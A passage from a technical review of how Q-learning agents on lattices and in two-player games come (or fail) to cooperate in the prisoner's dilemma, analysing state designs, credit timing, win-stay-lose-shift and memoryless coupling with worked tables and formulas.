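In the model of Ku and colleagues, all agents choose at once, and their choices form the next state. If an agent cooperates in round t, its next state is the number of neighbours that cooperated in that round, before they could see its move. They respond in round t + 1, after the agent has updated the score for its move in round t using a next state that would have been the same had it defected. The gain in next-state value is therefore zero, and ΔQ tends towards −b even if every neighbour reciprocates. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) includes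 a general version of this result, in which the best action by the Q-values is the one with the highest immediate reward if actions do not influence the next state.

The imaginary neighbours that repeat the agent's last move show where the credit goes. Here the agent counts its cooperating neighbours and makes one exploratory defection after a long spell of mutual cooperation:

| Round | State | Agent's move | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff | Entry updated | Next state |
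|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | C | 4 | 1.0 | Q(4, C) | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | D | 4 | 1.1 | Q(4, D) | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | C | 0 | −0.1 | Q(4, C) | 0 |

The agent adds the gain from defecting to the score for defection. When the neighbours retaliate a round later, the agent is cooperating again, so it subtracts the loss from the score for cooperation. This may have happened in the three updates worked by hand, where two neighbours stopped cooperating just after the agent defected.

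Cooperation can still gain credit if the agent repeats its moves. In a run of defections, the second is penalised for the retaliation the first provoked, and in a run of cooperation, the second move is credited with the reward the first earned. But runs help only while the agent's preference is shifting. Once the preference in a state has settled, the agent deviates from it only by exploring at random. These exploratory moves are as likely as the preferred move to follow cooperation, so both actions receive the same share of the neighbours' rewards and retaliation, and defection's score drifts back towards a lead of b over cooperation's.

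A preference for cooperation is therefore unstable in this design. While it lasts, the neighbours cooperate in return and the score for cooperation stays high, but each exploratory defection appears to earn b more. Eventually the agent comes to prefer defection and defects repeatedly. The neighbours then defect in return, and the score for defection falls below the score for cooperation again. In two-player games, Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning: the impact of information perception*, found cooperation unstable when both players saw only the other's last action, but stable up to b ≈ 0.22 when both saw only their own.

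This difficulty is known in control theory. In *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, Kara and Yüksel (2021) studied agents that treat an incomplete observation as the full state in a POMDP, a decision problem whose true state is partly hidden. They point out that the usual convergence proofs do not cover this case, and that even if the scores converge, it is not obvious what they mean. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) shows that in soft Q-learning, a related method, the scores track averages that depend on how the agent behaves while it learns, and that convergence does not guarantee a nearly optimal policy. On the lattice, an agent that moves in runs and one that moves at random could therefore learn different scores for the same action among the same neighbours.

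Kara and Yüksel's remedy is to let the agent use a window of its past observations and actions. A lattice learner needs at least its own last action to close the gap in timing. The two-state design, as in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, and the ten-state design of Sheng and colleagues both record that action. With ten states, the second round of the example would end in the state "defected, four neighbours cooperated". The loss in the third round would then lower the scores in that state's row, but not those for mutual cooperation. The next time the agent defected against four cooperators, its target would include the lower value, so the neighbours' response would reach the right entry one update late.

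The six-state design, which adds the agent's own action to the count, also closes the gap but introduces a bias. If n neighbours cooperate, cooperating takes the agent to state n + 1 and defecting takes it to state n. The agent then prefers to cooperate when γ times the average of V(n + 1) − V(n) exceeds b, which can happen even if the neighbours do not respond to the agent's actions. Consider an agent that always defects except when exploring, and whose neighbours slowly become more or less cooperative for reasons unrelated to what it does. Its scores for state 4 come mostly from times when four neighbours cooperated, and those for state 3 from times when three did. If it tries cooperating while three neighbours cooperate, it lands in state 4, and its target includes the value of a more cooperative neighbourhood than the one it is in.

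The same bias affects an agent that nearly always cooperates. When it tries defecting among three cooperators, it lands in state 3, which it knows mostly from times when only two neighbours cooperated, so defection appears to have made its surroundings worse. A difference of 0.111 between adjacent rows is enough for the bias to matter, and one more cooperating neighbour is worth 0.275 in a single round. A positive ΔQ in a six-state table is therefore weaker evidence that neighbours reward cooperation than one in a ten-state table. Researchers could measure the bias by training a learner against a recording of its neighbours' moves, since the recorded moves would not change in response to what the learner does.

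### Learning among learners

Even a complete record of the last round would not restore the guarantee that Watkins and Dayan proved for a single agent. Their theorem makes four main assumptions, and the lattice clearly satisfies only one:

| Assumption | On the lattice |
|---|---|
| Payoffs are bounded | Holds: they lie between −0.1 and 1.1 |
| The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often | Holds only for states that keep occurring |
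| Learning rates shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite | Fails: α stays at 0.1 |
| Average payoffs and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action | Fails: they also depend on what the neighbours have learned |

Because α is constant, the scores keep fluctuating. A target 1 lower than usual lowers a score by 0.1, which equals defection's entire advantage, so one unlucky round can reverse a preference. Shrinking α would remove these fluctuations, but the agent would then respond more and more slowly to neighbours that are still changing. For this reason, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) keep both α and ε constant in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*.

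The failure of the last assumption is more serious. Cooperating among three cooperators may lead to good rounds for a while and bad ones later, because the agent's neighbours have revised their own Q-tables. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that in multi-agent reinforcement learning, this non-stationarity is more pronounced the less agents know about each other's policies. Lattice learners know only as much about their neighbours' policies as they can infer from one round of moves.

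In their proof that Q-learning converges, Watkins and Dayan imagine each past experience written on a card, with the state, the action, the payoff and the next state. They define an artificial game in which the player moves by drawing cards from this deck. At each stage, the agent's Q-values are exactly the optimal values for that game. As the deck grows, the game comes to resemble the real environment, so the Q-values approach the correct ones. When the neighbours are learning too, the older cards record how they used to behave. The deck then mixes several environments and may not come to resemble any one of them.

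*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the same point about the values themselves. Treating the other agents as part of the environment is exact as long as their behaviour is fixed. The agent then has a single set of correct values to learn, and each full round of recalculation shrinks the error in its estimates to at most γ times its previous size. When the others learn at the same time, the correct values change, and the agent's estimates become an average over changing opponents that is not the value of any fixed game. Independent learners still sometimes converge in practice. For games where all agents share one reward, *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* attributes this to the reward consistently favouring actions that are good for everyone. That explanation does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where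 agents have separate rewards and a defector gains at its neighbours' expense.

The condition that γ times the gain must exceed b is still useful when the neighbours are also learning, but it only describes the current moment. It predicts which way an agent's preference would move if all the neighbours stopped learning, provided the agent's state recorded enough. Meylahn and Schäfer analyse two learners in the same way, treating each one's opponent as fixed at any given moment. Each learner then has a best response, but the pair never stops switching between combinations of strategies. Meylahn and Schäfer expect a combination to break down most easily in the state where the two scores are closest, because the smallest fluctuation can reverse their order there. A lattice learner's Q-table at a single moment may likewise contain preferences that will not last. Ku and colleagues therefore measure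 the share of agents with a positive ΔQ over the last 10,000 rounds and across 50 runs.

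## What two learners teach each other

On a lattice, an agent and its four neighbours all update their Q-tables at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused which. With only two players, researchers can follow each step. Two players can also practise direct reciprocity in the strict sense, because each directs its actions at the other alone. If Q-learners reciprocate at all, they should therefore do so in the two-player game.

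### Three ways of observing the game

Zheng, Ding and colleagues gave each player a Q-table with one row for cooperation and one for defection, and varied whose last action the rows represented. They used the lattice payoffs and the usual learning settings.

| What the players observe | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Each observes the other's last action | Cooperation is unstable even at small b and gives way to mutual defection as b grows |
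| Each observes its own last action | Mutual cooperation up to b ≈ 0.22, either mutual cooperation or mutual defection up to b ≈ 0.32, mutual defection above that |
| One observes its own last action, the other observes its opponent's | Cooperation emerges, breaks down and returns; at large b, mutual defection |

Two players that observed each other could learn tit-for-tat, but cooperation did not last, even when they started with similar preferences. Exploratory defections slowly raised the score for defecting against a cooperator, as expected if retaliation comes too late to lower that score. One player then exploited the other until the victim stopped cooperating, and the roles reversed. In the end, neither player cooperated, whether the other had last cooperated or defected.

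Cooperation was much more stable between players that observed only their own last move, although these players cannot reciprocate. If the opponent's Q-table is fixed, its next move depends only on its own last move and on chance. Defecting against it therefore earns b more and does not lower later payoffs. Cooperating is never a best response to such a table, so the stability of mutual cooperation must come from how the players keep revising their scores.

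Such players also rarely leave mutual defection. If one cooperates alone, the other earns 1 + b for defecting and becomes more inclined to defect. To escape, both have to try cooperation in the same round, which happens about once in 40,000 rounds at ε = 0.01. Between b ≈ 0.22 and b ≈ 0.32, the starting scores determine which outcome a pair reaches and stays in.

### How a mixed pair learns to cooperate

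In the mixed pair, both players observe the last action of the same player. Zheng, Ding and colleagues call this player M, for "me", and its opponent Y, for "you". They traced a typical run at b = 0.2 in which M at first preferred to defect in both states, while Y preferred to cooperate after M had cooperated and to defect after M had defected. Y thus began with tit-for-tat. Cooperation emerged in five steps. Step 1 shows these starting preferences, and each later step changed one preference:

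| Step | Moves of M and Y after M cooperated | Moves of M and Y after M defected | Resulting play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | D, D | Both defect |
| 2 | D, C | C, D | The players take turns exploiting each other |
| 3 | C, C | C, D | Both cooperate |
| 4 | C, D | C, D | Y exploits M |
| 5 | D, D | C, D | M cooperates only every other round |

Mutual defection has a payoff of zero, so each round in step 1 lowers a player's score for defecting by 1%. M's score for defecting eventually drops below its score for cooperating, and M tries cooperation. Y responds by cooperating one round later, but by then M is defecting again.

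Exploration ends this cycle. When M happens to cooperate twice in a row, Y cooperates with it, M earns 1, and Y cooperates again in the next round. M's score for continuing to cooperate rises until both players cooperate steadily.

Both learners still defect occasionally when they explore. If M defects, it earns 1.2, but Y retaliates and M earns −0.2 in the next round. If Y defects, it also earns 1.2, but M does not observe the defection and keeps cooperating. Y's score for defection therefore rises faster, and Y begins to exploit M. M still cooperates for a while because mutual cooperation has left it with a high score for cooperating.

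Repeated payoffs of −0.2 eventually lower that score enough that M starts to defect after cooperating. Y can now exploit M only every other round, so its average payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Y's score for defecting falls too, and Y goes back to cooperating.

In step 3, Y's Q-table meets the criterion for full reciprocity, since its preference changes sign with M's last move. M cooperates in both states, which is its best response to tit-for-tat. Geng and colleagues show that tit-for-tat leads a learning opponent to cooperate unconditionally if the opponent's discount factor γ is high enough. With the lattice payoffs, γ must exceed b/(1 + b), or about 0.17 at b = 0.2. But once Y's reciprocity has led M to cooperate unconditionally, Y's best response is to defect rather than keep reciprocating.

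In step 5, M changes its preference because cooperating has become less rewarding. Its Q-table contains no rule for responding to Y's defection. Zheng, Ding and colleagues describe M's response as "punishment-like", and an observer who saw only the moves might mistake it for reciprocity.

The pair repeats steps 3 to 5 many times, with an average cooperation level above 0.8. In step 5, though, M loses 0.2 each time it cooperates after its own defection. Its score for cooperating in that state gradually falls until M defects there too, and the next spell of exploitation ends in lasting mutual defection. The pair escapes when both players happen to try cooperating at the same time, but they go through several more spells of exploitation before they cooperate steadily again. Still, mixed pairs reached full cooperation about ten times faster than pairs that observed only themselves, and above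 b ≈ 0.26 they also cooperated more on average.

### Win-stay-lose-shift

Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, let each player observe both players' last actions, so each Q-table has four rows. At b = 0.2, pairs with a small learning rate and a large discount factor settled into a high level of cooperation. Both players used win-stay-lose-shift, a strategy that repeats the last action after a good payoff (1 or 1 + b) and changes it after a bad one (0 or −b).

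The following table compares it with tit-for-tat. The last column gives the cooperation preference ΔQ that a learner would develop against a win-stay-lose-shift player at b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, calculated without exploration:

| Last round (own move, other's move) | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift | ΔQ for win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | C | C | +0.7 |
| C, D | D | D | −1.1 |
| D, C | C | D | −1.1 |
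| D, D | D | C | +0.7 |

Tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift agree after the player's own cooperation and differ after its own defection. Tit-for-tat depends only on the other player's last move. Win-stay-lose-shift depends on whether the two players' moves matched, so after defecting, a player defects again against a cooperator but cooperates with a fellow defector. By the criterion of learned reciprocity, win-stay-lose-shift is fully reciprocal after the player's own cooperation and the reverse after its own defection. A Q-table with two rows cannot represent this strategy because the table merges situations that require opposite actions.

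The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift appears after a mistake. Suppose one player defects by exploring in round 2:

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay-lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

Two tit-for-tat players keep alternating until one of them explores again. Two win-stay-lose-shift players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. The player that deviated gains b in round 2 and loses 1 in round 3, so deviating lowers its discounted payoff if γ > b. For the lattice payoffs, the general condition that Geng and colleagues derive reduces to this inequality.

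A fixed rule of this kind can also be an equilibrium between learners. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, studied players that take turns learning the best strategy against each other. They found that only three of the 16 deterministic strategies based on the last round can form an equilibrium when both players use the same one: always defect, win-stay-lose-shift and grim trigger, which here means cooperating only after mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat is not among them, for the same reason that Y abandoned it.

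Grim trigger requires less concern for the future than win-stay-lose-shift, but it works badly with exploration. At ε = 0.01, one of the two players defects by accident about once in 100 rounds. Both then keep defecting until they happen to cooperate in the same round, which takes about 40,000 rounds. Both players would therefore cooperate in only about 0.25% of rounds, even though their Q-tables favor cooperating after mutual cooperation.

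The condition γ > b ensures only that win-stay-lose-shift is a best response to itself, not that two learners will find it. At b = 0.2, Ding and colleagues calculated that high cooperation requires γ to exceed about 0.57. They compared two responses to exploitation. A player can retaliate at once and return to mutual cooperation, or it can tolerate an opponent that defects every other round:

| Discount factor | Value of retaliating | Value of tolerating |
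|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 4.3 |

With γ = 0.5, the player gives too much weight to the immediate loss from retaliating and too little to the cooperation that would follow.

Cooperation also depends on the learning rate, α. At γ = 0.9, the calculated boundary lies at α ≈ 0.51, where one unexpected retaliation can reverse an exploiter's preference. Ding and colleagues attribute the loss of cooperation at higher learning rates to players changing so readily that they cannot predict each other. Their simulations match both boundaries well.

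Near the boundary, one player often cooperated throughout while the other alternated between cooperation and defection. At b = 0.2, the tolerant player then averages 0.4 per round and the exploiter 1.1. Ding and colleagues regard such tolerance as an early warning that cooperation is about to fail. The average cooperation level can mislead here, because the pair cooperates in three quarters of its moves even though one player never responds to exploitation.

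### How chance helps players find cooperation

Always defect is also an equilibrium, so it is not obvious why so many pairs end up with win-stay-lose-shift. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) examined this question in three stages in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*. They used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning whose target uses the average score of the agent's next action instead of the best score. Their players also observed both players' last actions.

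They first calculated which strategies were stable. With the lattice payoffs, win-stay-lose-shift is stable when the discount factor γ exceeds b/(1 − ε)², so a higher exploration rate ε makes it harder to sustain. At b = 0.2, the required γ rises from about 0.20 at ε = 0.01 to 0.41 at ε = 0.3.

They then removed chance from the learning process by having the players update every score using its exact average target instead of learning from individual rounds. At most 40–50% of pairs with random starting scores reached win-stay-lose-shift, and only when the learning and exploration rates were both small. When players switched completely to the best response at each update, the share was at most 1.6%.

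Finally, Barfuss and Meylahn restored some of the randomness by letting players learn from batches of a few thousand rounds. The share of pairs using win-stay-lose-shift rose above 80%. A batch gives only an approximate average, and the errors sometimes push a pair from one equilibrium to another. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that pairs accumulate in win-stay-lose-shift because it withstands these errors better than the alternatives. In their simulations, the shares of pairs using grim trigger and always-defect rose at first and then fell, as this explanation predicts.

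Players that updated after every round also came to cooperate almost always, but they needed around a million rounds, while those that learned from batches needed around 100,000. Geng and colleagues likewise found that pairs starting from always defect moved to win-stay-lose-shift, and they attribute this move to sampling errors. They calculate that these errors shrink with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves them.

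In these studies, chance helps players find a strategy that is already worth keeping, but the incentive to cooperate still comes from the opponent's response. The agreement between these studies is also stronger evidence than that between the lattice studies, because several separate teams found the same strategy using both simulations and equilibrium calculations.

### Cooperation without any memory

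Two Q-learners can also cooperate most of the time without observing previous rounds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied players whose Q-tables have a single row, with one score for cooperating and one for defecting. Each player had two dollars and could invest them in a shared pool, which grew by a factor g between 1 and 2 before the players split it equally. Investing costs a player 2 − g and gives the other player g, so this is a donation game and defecting always earns more.

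In the simulations, players learned to defect when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time, with short, irregular spells of defection. These players cannot retaliate or reward because they do not condition their actions on anything.

The cause is that a player updates only the score of the action it has just taken. A worked example with the lattice payoffs at b = 0.1 and the usual learning settings shows the effect. Players A and B have cooperated for a long time, and A's trial defections have just raised its score for defecting slightly above its score for cooperating:

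| Round | Moves of A and B | A's scores for C and D | B's scores for C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10.00, 10.01 | 10.00, 9.95 |
| 1 | D, C | 10.00, 10.02 | 9.89, 9.95 |
| 2 | D, D | 10.00, 9.92 | 9.89, 9.85 |
| 3 | C, C | 10.00, 9.92 | 9.89, 9.85 |

A exploits B in round 1, which lowers B's score for cooperating enough that B defects too. In round 2, mutual defection lowers both players' scores for defecting and leaves their scores for cooperating unchanged. A's score for cooperating therefore still reflects the earlier period of mutual cooperation, and both players cooperate again. A would need about six more successful trial defections to prefer defection again. At one every 200 rounds, that takes about 1,200 rounds, or less if B's exploration interferes.

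Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling because the players' scores become correlated even though each explores independently. A and B have no strategy for responding to each other, but their moves in the example match those of two win-stay-lose-shift players after a mistake: one player defects, both defect in the next round, and then both cooperate.

The same process may explain the stable cooperation between players that observe only their own last action. Their Q-tables don't record the opponent's move, but being exploited lowers a player's score for cooperating and can make it defect. This may also explain some of the cooperation in Ding and colleagues' simulations. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, their players still cooperated occasionally, although no response from the opponent could have made this worthwhile. Payoffs lie between −0.2 and 1.2 at b = 0.2, so the discounted difference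 between the best and worst possible futures is only about 0.16, less than what a player gives up by cooperating. These pairs also tended to switch together between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as coupled players do.

Banchio and Mantegazza analysed the process by treating the many small updates as continuous motion. Where cooperation has the higher score, trial defections raise the score for defecting. Where defection has the higher score, mutual defection lowers it. The scores can therefore remain at the boundary where they are equal, which Geng and colleagues call a pseudo-equilibrium. Both papers arrive at the same condition, which for the lattice payoffs is:

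ε < 1 − √(b/(1 + b))

At b = 0.1, the pseudo-equilibrium exists whenever the exploration rate is below about 0.70. The usual rate of 0.01 is far lower. According to Geng and colleagues' formula, players at this usual rate would prefer cooperation more than 99.9% of the time.

That figure assumes very small updates and two players with identical scores. When Banchio and Mantegazza allowed the players' scores to differ, the scores moved chaotically but stayed near the boundary and had similar averages. The starting scores must also be high enough. The result shows that the usual settings permit high cooperation without reciprocity, but it does not prove that learners on the lattice cooperate for this reason, because they start far below 10, the value of lasting cooperation.

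Banchio and Mantegazza also identified a way to remove the effect. Suppose a player updates both scores after every round, using the payoff that the other action would have earned. With only one row, both targets contain the same future value and differ only by b, so each update changes the cooperation preference as follows:

ΔQ ← (1 − α) ΔQ − αb

Whatever the opponent does, ΔQ approaches −b and the player learns to defect. Banchio and Mantegazza proved a more general version of this result for games with a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the others do. They also used it to explain earlier simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in which price-setting algorithms kept prices high if they updated the estimated value of only the price they had charged, but learned to compete if they updated the values of all prices.

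This suggests a test for reciprocity. If players observe both last actions, the two actions lead to different rows, so their targets can contain different future values. A player that updated both scores against a win-stay-lose-shift opponent would still learn the earlier table's preferences of +0.7 and −1.1, because they reflect real differences in how the opponent responds. Updating both scores should therefore remove cooperation caused by outdated scores but leave win-stay-lose-shift as a best response.

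High cooperation can thus come from players that respond to each other, players that always cooperate or players that observe nothing, and researchers have to read the Q-table to tell them apart. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) classifies pairs by their learned strategies instead of their cooperation rate. A pair counts as cooperative if it returns from mutual defection to cooperation and neither player lets the other exploit it repeatedly. This excludes grim trigger, but two unconditional cooperators would pass, since neither ever defects against the other. To establish reciprocity, researchers must also compare the Q-table rows in which the opponent cooperated with those in which it defected, including rows the pair rarely visits once it has settled into cooperation.

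## What a population of Q-learners learns on its own

When every agent on the lattice is an ordinary Q-learner, no agent punishes defectors or follows a fixed rule, so any reciprocity in the Q-tables must come from learning. At b = 0.1, these populations cooperate moderately. Agents are more willing to cooperate when more of their neighbours do, but the published averages of ΔQ for such populations favour defection in every state.

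### Two benchmarks

Sheng and colleagues measured a cooperation level f_C of about 0.29 among learners with ten states. Zhao and colleagues found a level of about 0.47 among learners with six states, once with punishment switched off and again in the study of mixed populations, when there were no threshold players. One of these simulations ran for at least 10 million rounds before measurement and the other for at least 1 million, so 0.47 is probably a lasting level.

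The ten-state agents received the sum of their four payoffs, while the agents in the mixed-population study received the average, so the gap between 0.29 and 0.47 does not show that agents cooperate less when they observe more.

Under the update rule, multiplying all payoffs and starting scores by four would multiply every later score by four and leave every agent's choices unchanged. Summing the payoffs instead of averaging them therefore matters only because both designs kept the starting scores between 0 and 1. Starting in that range with summed payoffs is like starting between 0 and 0.25 with averaged ones. The difference should fade wherever agents update their scores often.

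The state design is therefore the more likely cause of the gap. The six-state table can make cooperation look rewarding even if no neighbour responds, and this bias would push f_C in the observed direction. A simulation with ten states and averaged payoffs would separate the two effects.

A cooperation level of 0.47 is also close to the 0.5 that agents would reach by choosing at random, so it is weak evidence that they have learned anything about their neighbours. Zhao and colleagues explain cooperation using Q-tables from populations with punishment or threshold players, so those tables do not establish what plain learners have learned.

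Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Oscillatory evolution of collective behavior in evolutionary games played with reinforcement learning*, simulated 10,000 Q-learners that had no fixed neighbours and observed only their own last action. In each round, one agent played against all the others and updated its scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell to ε/2, the level that exploration alone produces. This is the expected result if cooperation depends on neighbours' responses, because one agent's move could hardly affect how thousands of others treated it later. However, the missing neighbours may not fully explain the difference from the lattice, because these agents used a learning rate of 0.9, and fast learning also destroys cooperation between two players.

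### Preferences in the ten-state population

Sheng and colleagues averaged ΔQ over the population for each of the ten states. At first, the averages moved in opposite directions for agents that had just cooperated and agents that had just defected. In the end, all ten were negative. They were lowest, at about −4, for agents surrounded by four defectors, whether the agents themselves had last cooperated or defected.

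With summed payoffs, an agent earns 4b, or 0.4, less in a single round by cooperating than by defecting. An average ΔQ of −4 is ten times as large. One likely reason is that an agent's score for an action goes out of date once it stops taking that action. The score for cooperating stays low after the bad rounds that made the agent stop, while the score for defecting can recover as the neighbourhood improves. The average of −4 is therefore better evidence of which action agents prefer than of how much they would lose by taking the other one.

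If every agent had the average preferences, cooperation would come only from exploration, and f_C would be 0.005. The measured level is almost 60 times as high. Sheng and colleagues attribute the difference to individual agents that still had a positive ΔQ.

### Varying the number of neighbours

Ku and colleagues give the most detailed account of plain learners. Their agents observe only how many neighbours cooperated, and the number of neighbours, k, ranges from 1 to 12. Up to k = 4, each agent's neighbours are drawn at random from the four nearest cells. Larger neighbourhoods add diagonal cells and then cells farther away.

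For each state, Ku and colleagues counted the agents with a positive ΔQ. They divided the number of cooperating neighbours by k to compare neighbourhoods of different sizes. On the lattice, the share of agents that preferred cooperation rose steadily with the share of cooperating neighbours. The agents did not switch to defection in very cooperative surroundings, although Zhao and colleagues describe this switch for Q-learners in general.

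Ku and colleagues also tracked the mean ΔQ over time for k = 3 and k = 4. It was negative in every state, but closer to zero when more neighbours cooperated. By the criterion of learned reciprocity, the mean shows graded but not full reciprocity.

Cooperation was highest when agents had about three neighbours (k = 3) and lower with fewer or more. Agents with three neighbours were slightly more likely than others to prefer cooperation in almost every state. The most cooperative states had little influence on f_C because agents were seldom in them. Usually, no more than three of an agent's neighbours cooperated, even when it had many more neighbours.

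Ku and colleagues repeated the experiment on a scale-free network, where cooperation peaked among agents with four neighbours and hubs almost always defected. The share of agents preferring cooperation again rose with the share of cooperating neighbours, but it fell in the most cooperative states, especially for agents with many neighbours. Ku and colleagues attribute this fall to the fact that highly connected agents and highly cooperative surroundings were both rare.

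### How long agents keep cooperating

Ku and colleagues also measured how many rounds in a row an agent cooperated or defected and how often it switched. The last column of this table is a rough calculation from their figures:

| Neighbours | Rounds of cooperation in a row | Rounds of defection in a row | Switches per round | Implied share of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few | Very many | 0.02 | About 1% |
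| 2 | 8 | 20 | 0.089 | About 29% |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | – | About 29% |
| 12 | 1 | – | 0.14 | About 7% |

Agents with one neighbour defect persistently. Agents with three keep to an action for several rounds but change it regularly. Agents with 12 cooperate for only one round at a time, but they return to cooperation far more often than exploration alone would cause.

The averages for two and three neighbours imply the same level of cooperation, although the simulations show a peak at three. Rounding may explain this, but the averages also leave out differences between agents. With two neighbours, a spell of cooperation and a spell of defection together last an average of 28 rounds. If every agent matched this average, each would switch 0.071 times per round. The measured rate is 0.089, as expected if some agents switch often and others hardly ever.

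These spells are too short for exploration to explain most of the switches. An agent with a fixed preference for defection would cooperate only when exploring, about once in 200 rounds, which gives 0.01 switches per round, counting the switch back. The other switches must happen because the agent entered a different state or because new payoffs changed its preference. Only switches caused by a new state are conditional cooperation. Counting how often agents change their action while their state stays the same would show how common switches caused by new payoffs are.

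### Why cooperation peaks at three or four neighbours

Ku and colleagues attribute the peak to a balance between information and learning. Agents with one neighbour know too little about their surroundings, while agents with 12 have too many states to learn what to do in each of them. Their experiment with the learning rate α supports the second half of this explanation. Raising α, which makes agents learn faster, reduced the maximum level of cooperation in small neighbourhoods, where agents have plenty of experience to learn from, but increased cooperation in large ones, where they have few chances to learn.

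The first half is harder to test on the lattice, because k changes more than the amount of information. Each agent chooses which neighbours to observe, so below k = 4 it may observe a neighbour that does not observe it. If agents choose independently, the chance that an observed neighbour also observes the agent is 25% at k = 1, 50% at k = 2, 75% at k = 3 and 100% at k = 4. A neighbour that does not observe the agent cannot reciprocate, so some of the initial rise in cooperation may come from neighbours becoming able to respond.

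Cooperation still peaks at an intermediate number of neighbours on the scale-free network, where links run both ways, so one-way observation cannot fully explain the peak. But the scale-free network does not isolate the effect of information either, because agents with different numbers of neighbours there are also connected to different kinds of agents.

Larger neighbourhoods also weaken the reward for cooperating. Suppose an agent's probability of cooperating rises in a straight line with the share of cooperating neighbours, and let c be the total rise from no cooperating neighbours to all of them. An agent that cooperates adds 1/k to the share seen by each of its k neighbours. It therefore adds c to the expected number of cooperating neighbours in the next round, whatever k is. Each of those neighbours adds (1 + b)/k to its average payoff. Counting only this next round, cooperation pays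 if:

γc(1 + b)/k > b

At the usual settings, c must exceed about 0.1k:

| Neighbours | Smallest c that makes cooperation pay |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 1.21 |

A probability cannot rise by more than 1, so with ten or more neighbours this kind of graded reciprocity could not make up, within one round, for the payoff an agent gives up by cooperating. Cooperation would decline in large neighbourhoods even if agents had unlimited time to learn.

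This reasoning does not explain why the hubs defect, which remains unclear. Most of a hub's neighbours have few links, so the hub makes up a large part of what they observe and can influence them strongly. Each neighbour contributes little to the hub's average payoff, but the hub has many neighbours, and these two effects cancel out. A hub should therefore have more reason to cooperate than an agent whose neighbours are hubs. Incomplete learning is not an obvious explanation either, because hubs defect persistently, whereas lattice agents with 12 neighbours switch erratically.

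The discount factor γ had a stronger effect than the learning rate. Lowering γ reduced cooperation, which became negligible for every k when γ was 0.7 or less. This is evidence that agents cooperate because of what happens in later rounds. It is also evidence that coupled scores, the process that lets two players cooperate without memory, are not the main cause of cooperation on the lattice, because the condition for that process depends on b and ε but not on γ.

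### From preferences to a cooperation level

Ku and colleagues tested whether the learned preferences account for the level of cooperation by building a simplified model. It has no lattice and no learning. They took from the simulations the share of agents that prefer cooperation in state s, written π(s), and calculated the probability that an agent in that state cooperates:

p(s) = (1 − ε)π(s) + ε/2

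The overall cooperation level is the average of p(s), weighted by the state density ρ(s), the share of agents in each state:

f_C = Σ ρ(s) p(s)

To find these densities, the model treats all neighbours of an agent as if they were in the same state as the agent and chose independently. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ then simplifies to the binomial formula:

P(s → s′) = C(k, s′) p(s)^s′ [1 − p(s)]^(k − s′)

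Here C(k, s′) is the number of ways to choose s′ neighbours out of k. Repeating these transitions until the densities stop changing gives the predicted cooperation level.

A special case shows what graded reciprocity contributes. If p(s) rises in a straight line from a when no neighbour cooperates to a + c when all do, the cooperation level satisfies f_C = a + c f_C, so:

f_C = a/(1 − c)

For example, with the illustrative values a = 0.20 and c = 0.30, f_C is about 0.29. If agents did not respond to their neighbours, f_C would be 0.20. Reciprocity therefore raises cooperation by about 40%, but it only amplifies cooperation that already exists. If agents never cooperated among defectors, a would be zero, and f_C would be too unless c were 1. Raising the probability of cooperation by 0.03 in every state increases f_C by about 0.04, because each additional cooperator makes others more likely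 to cooperate.

In the model of Ku and colleagues, cooperation rises with k, peaks at moderate values and then falls, as it does in the simulations. The model matches the simulated state densities perfectly at k = 1. It is least accurate at k = 2, 3 and 4, where the moves of neighbouring agents are correlated, contrary to the model's assumption of independence. The fit is better again in large neighbourhoods.

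These are also the sizes at which agents cooperate most. In the model, an agent's action does not affect its next state, so neighbours cannot reward its cooperation or retaliate against its defection. The poorer fit is consistent with the idea that such responses matter in small neighbourhoods, although other correlations between neighbours could also cause it. The model also takes the preferences as an input, so it cannot explain why agents acquire them.

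### What averages conceal

Some agents can be fully reciprocal even when the mean ΔQ is negative. Suppose 20% of agents prefer cooperation when no neighbour cooperates and 50% prefer it when all do. At most 20% can prefer cooperation in both states, so at least 30% must prefer defection when no neighbour cooperates and cooperation when all do, which is full reciprocity. In general, the share of fully reciprocal agents is at least as large as the rise in the share preferring cooperation between these two states. The lattice results of Ku and colleagues therefore imply that some agents have fully reciprocal Q-tables, even though the mean ΔQ never crosses zero.

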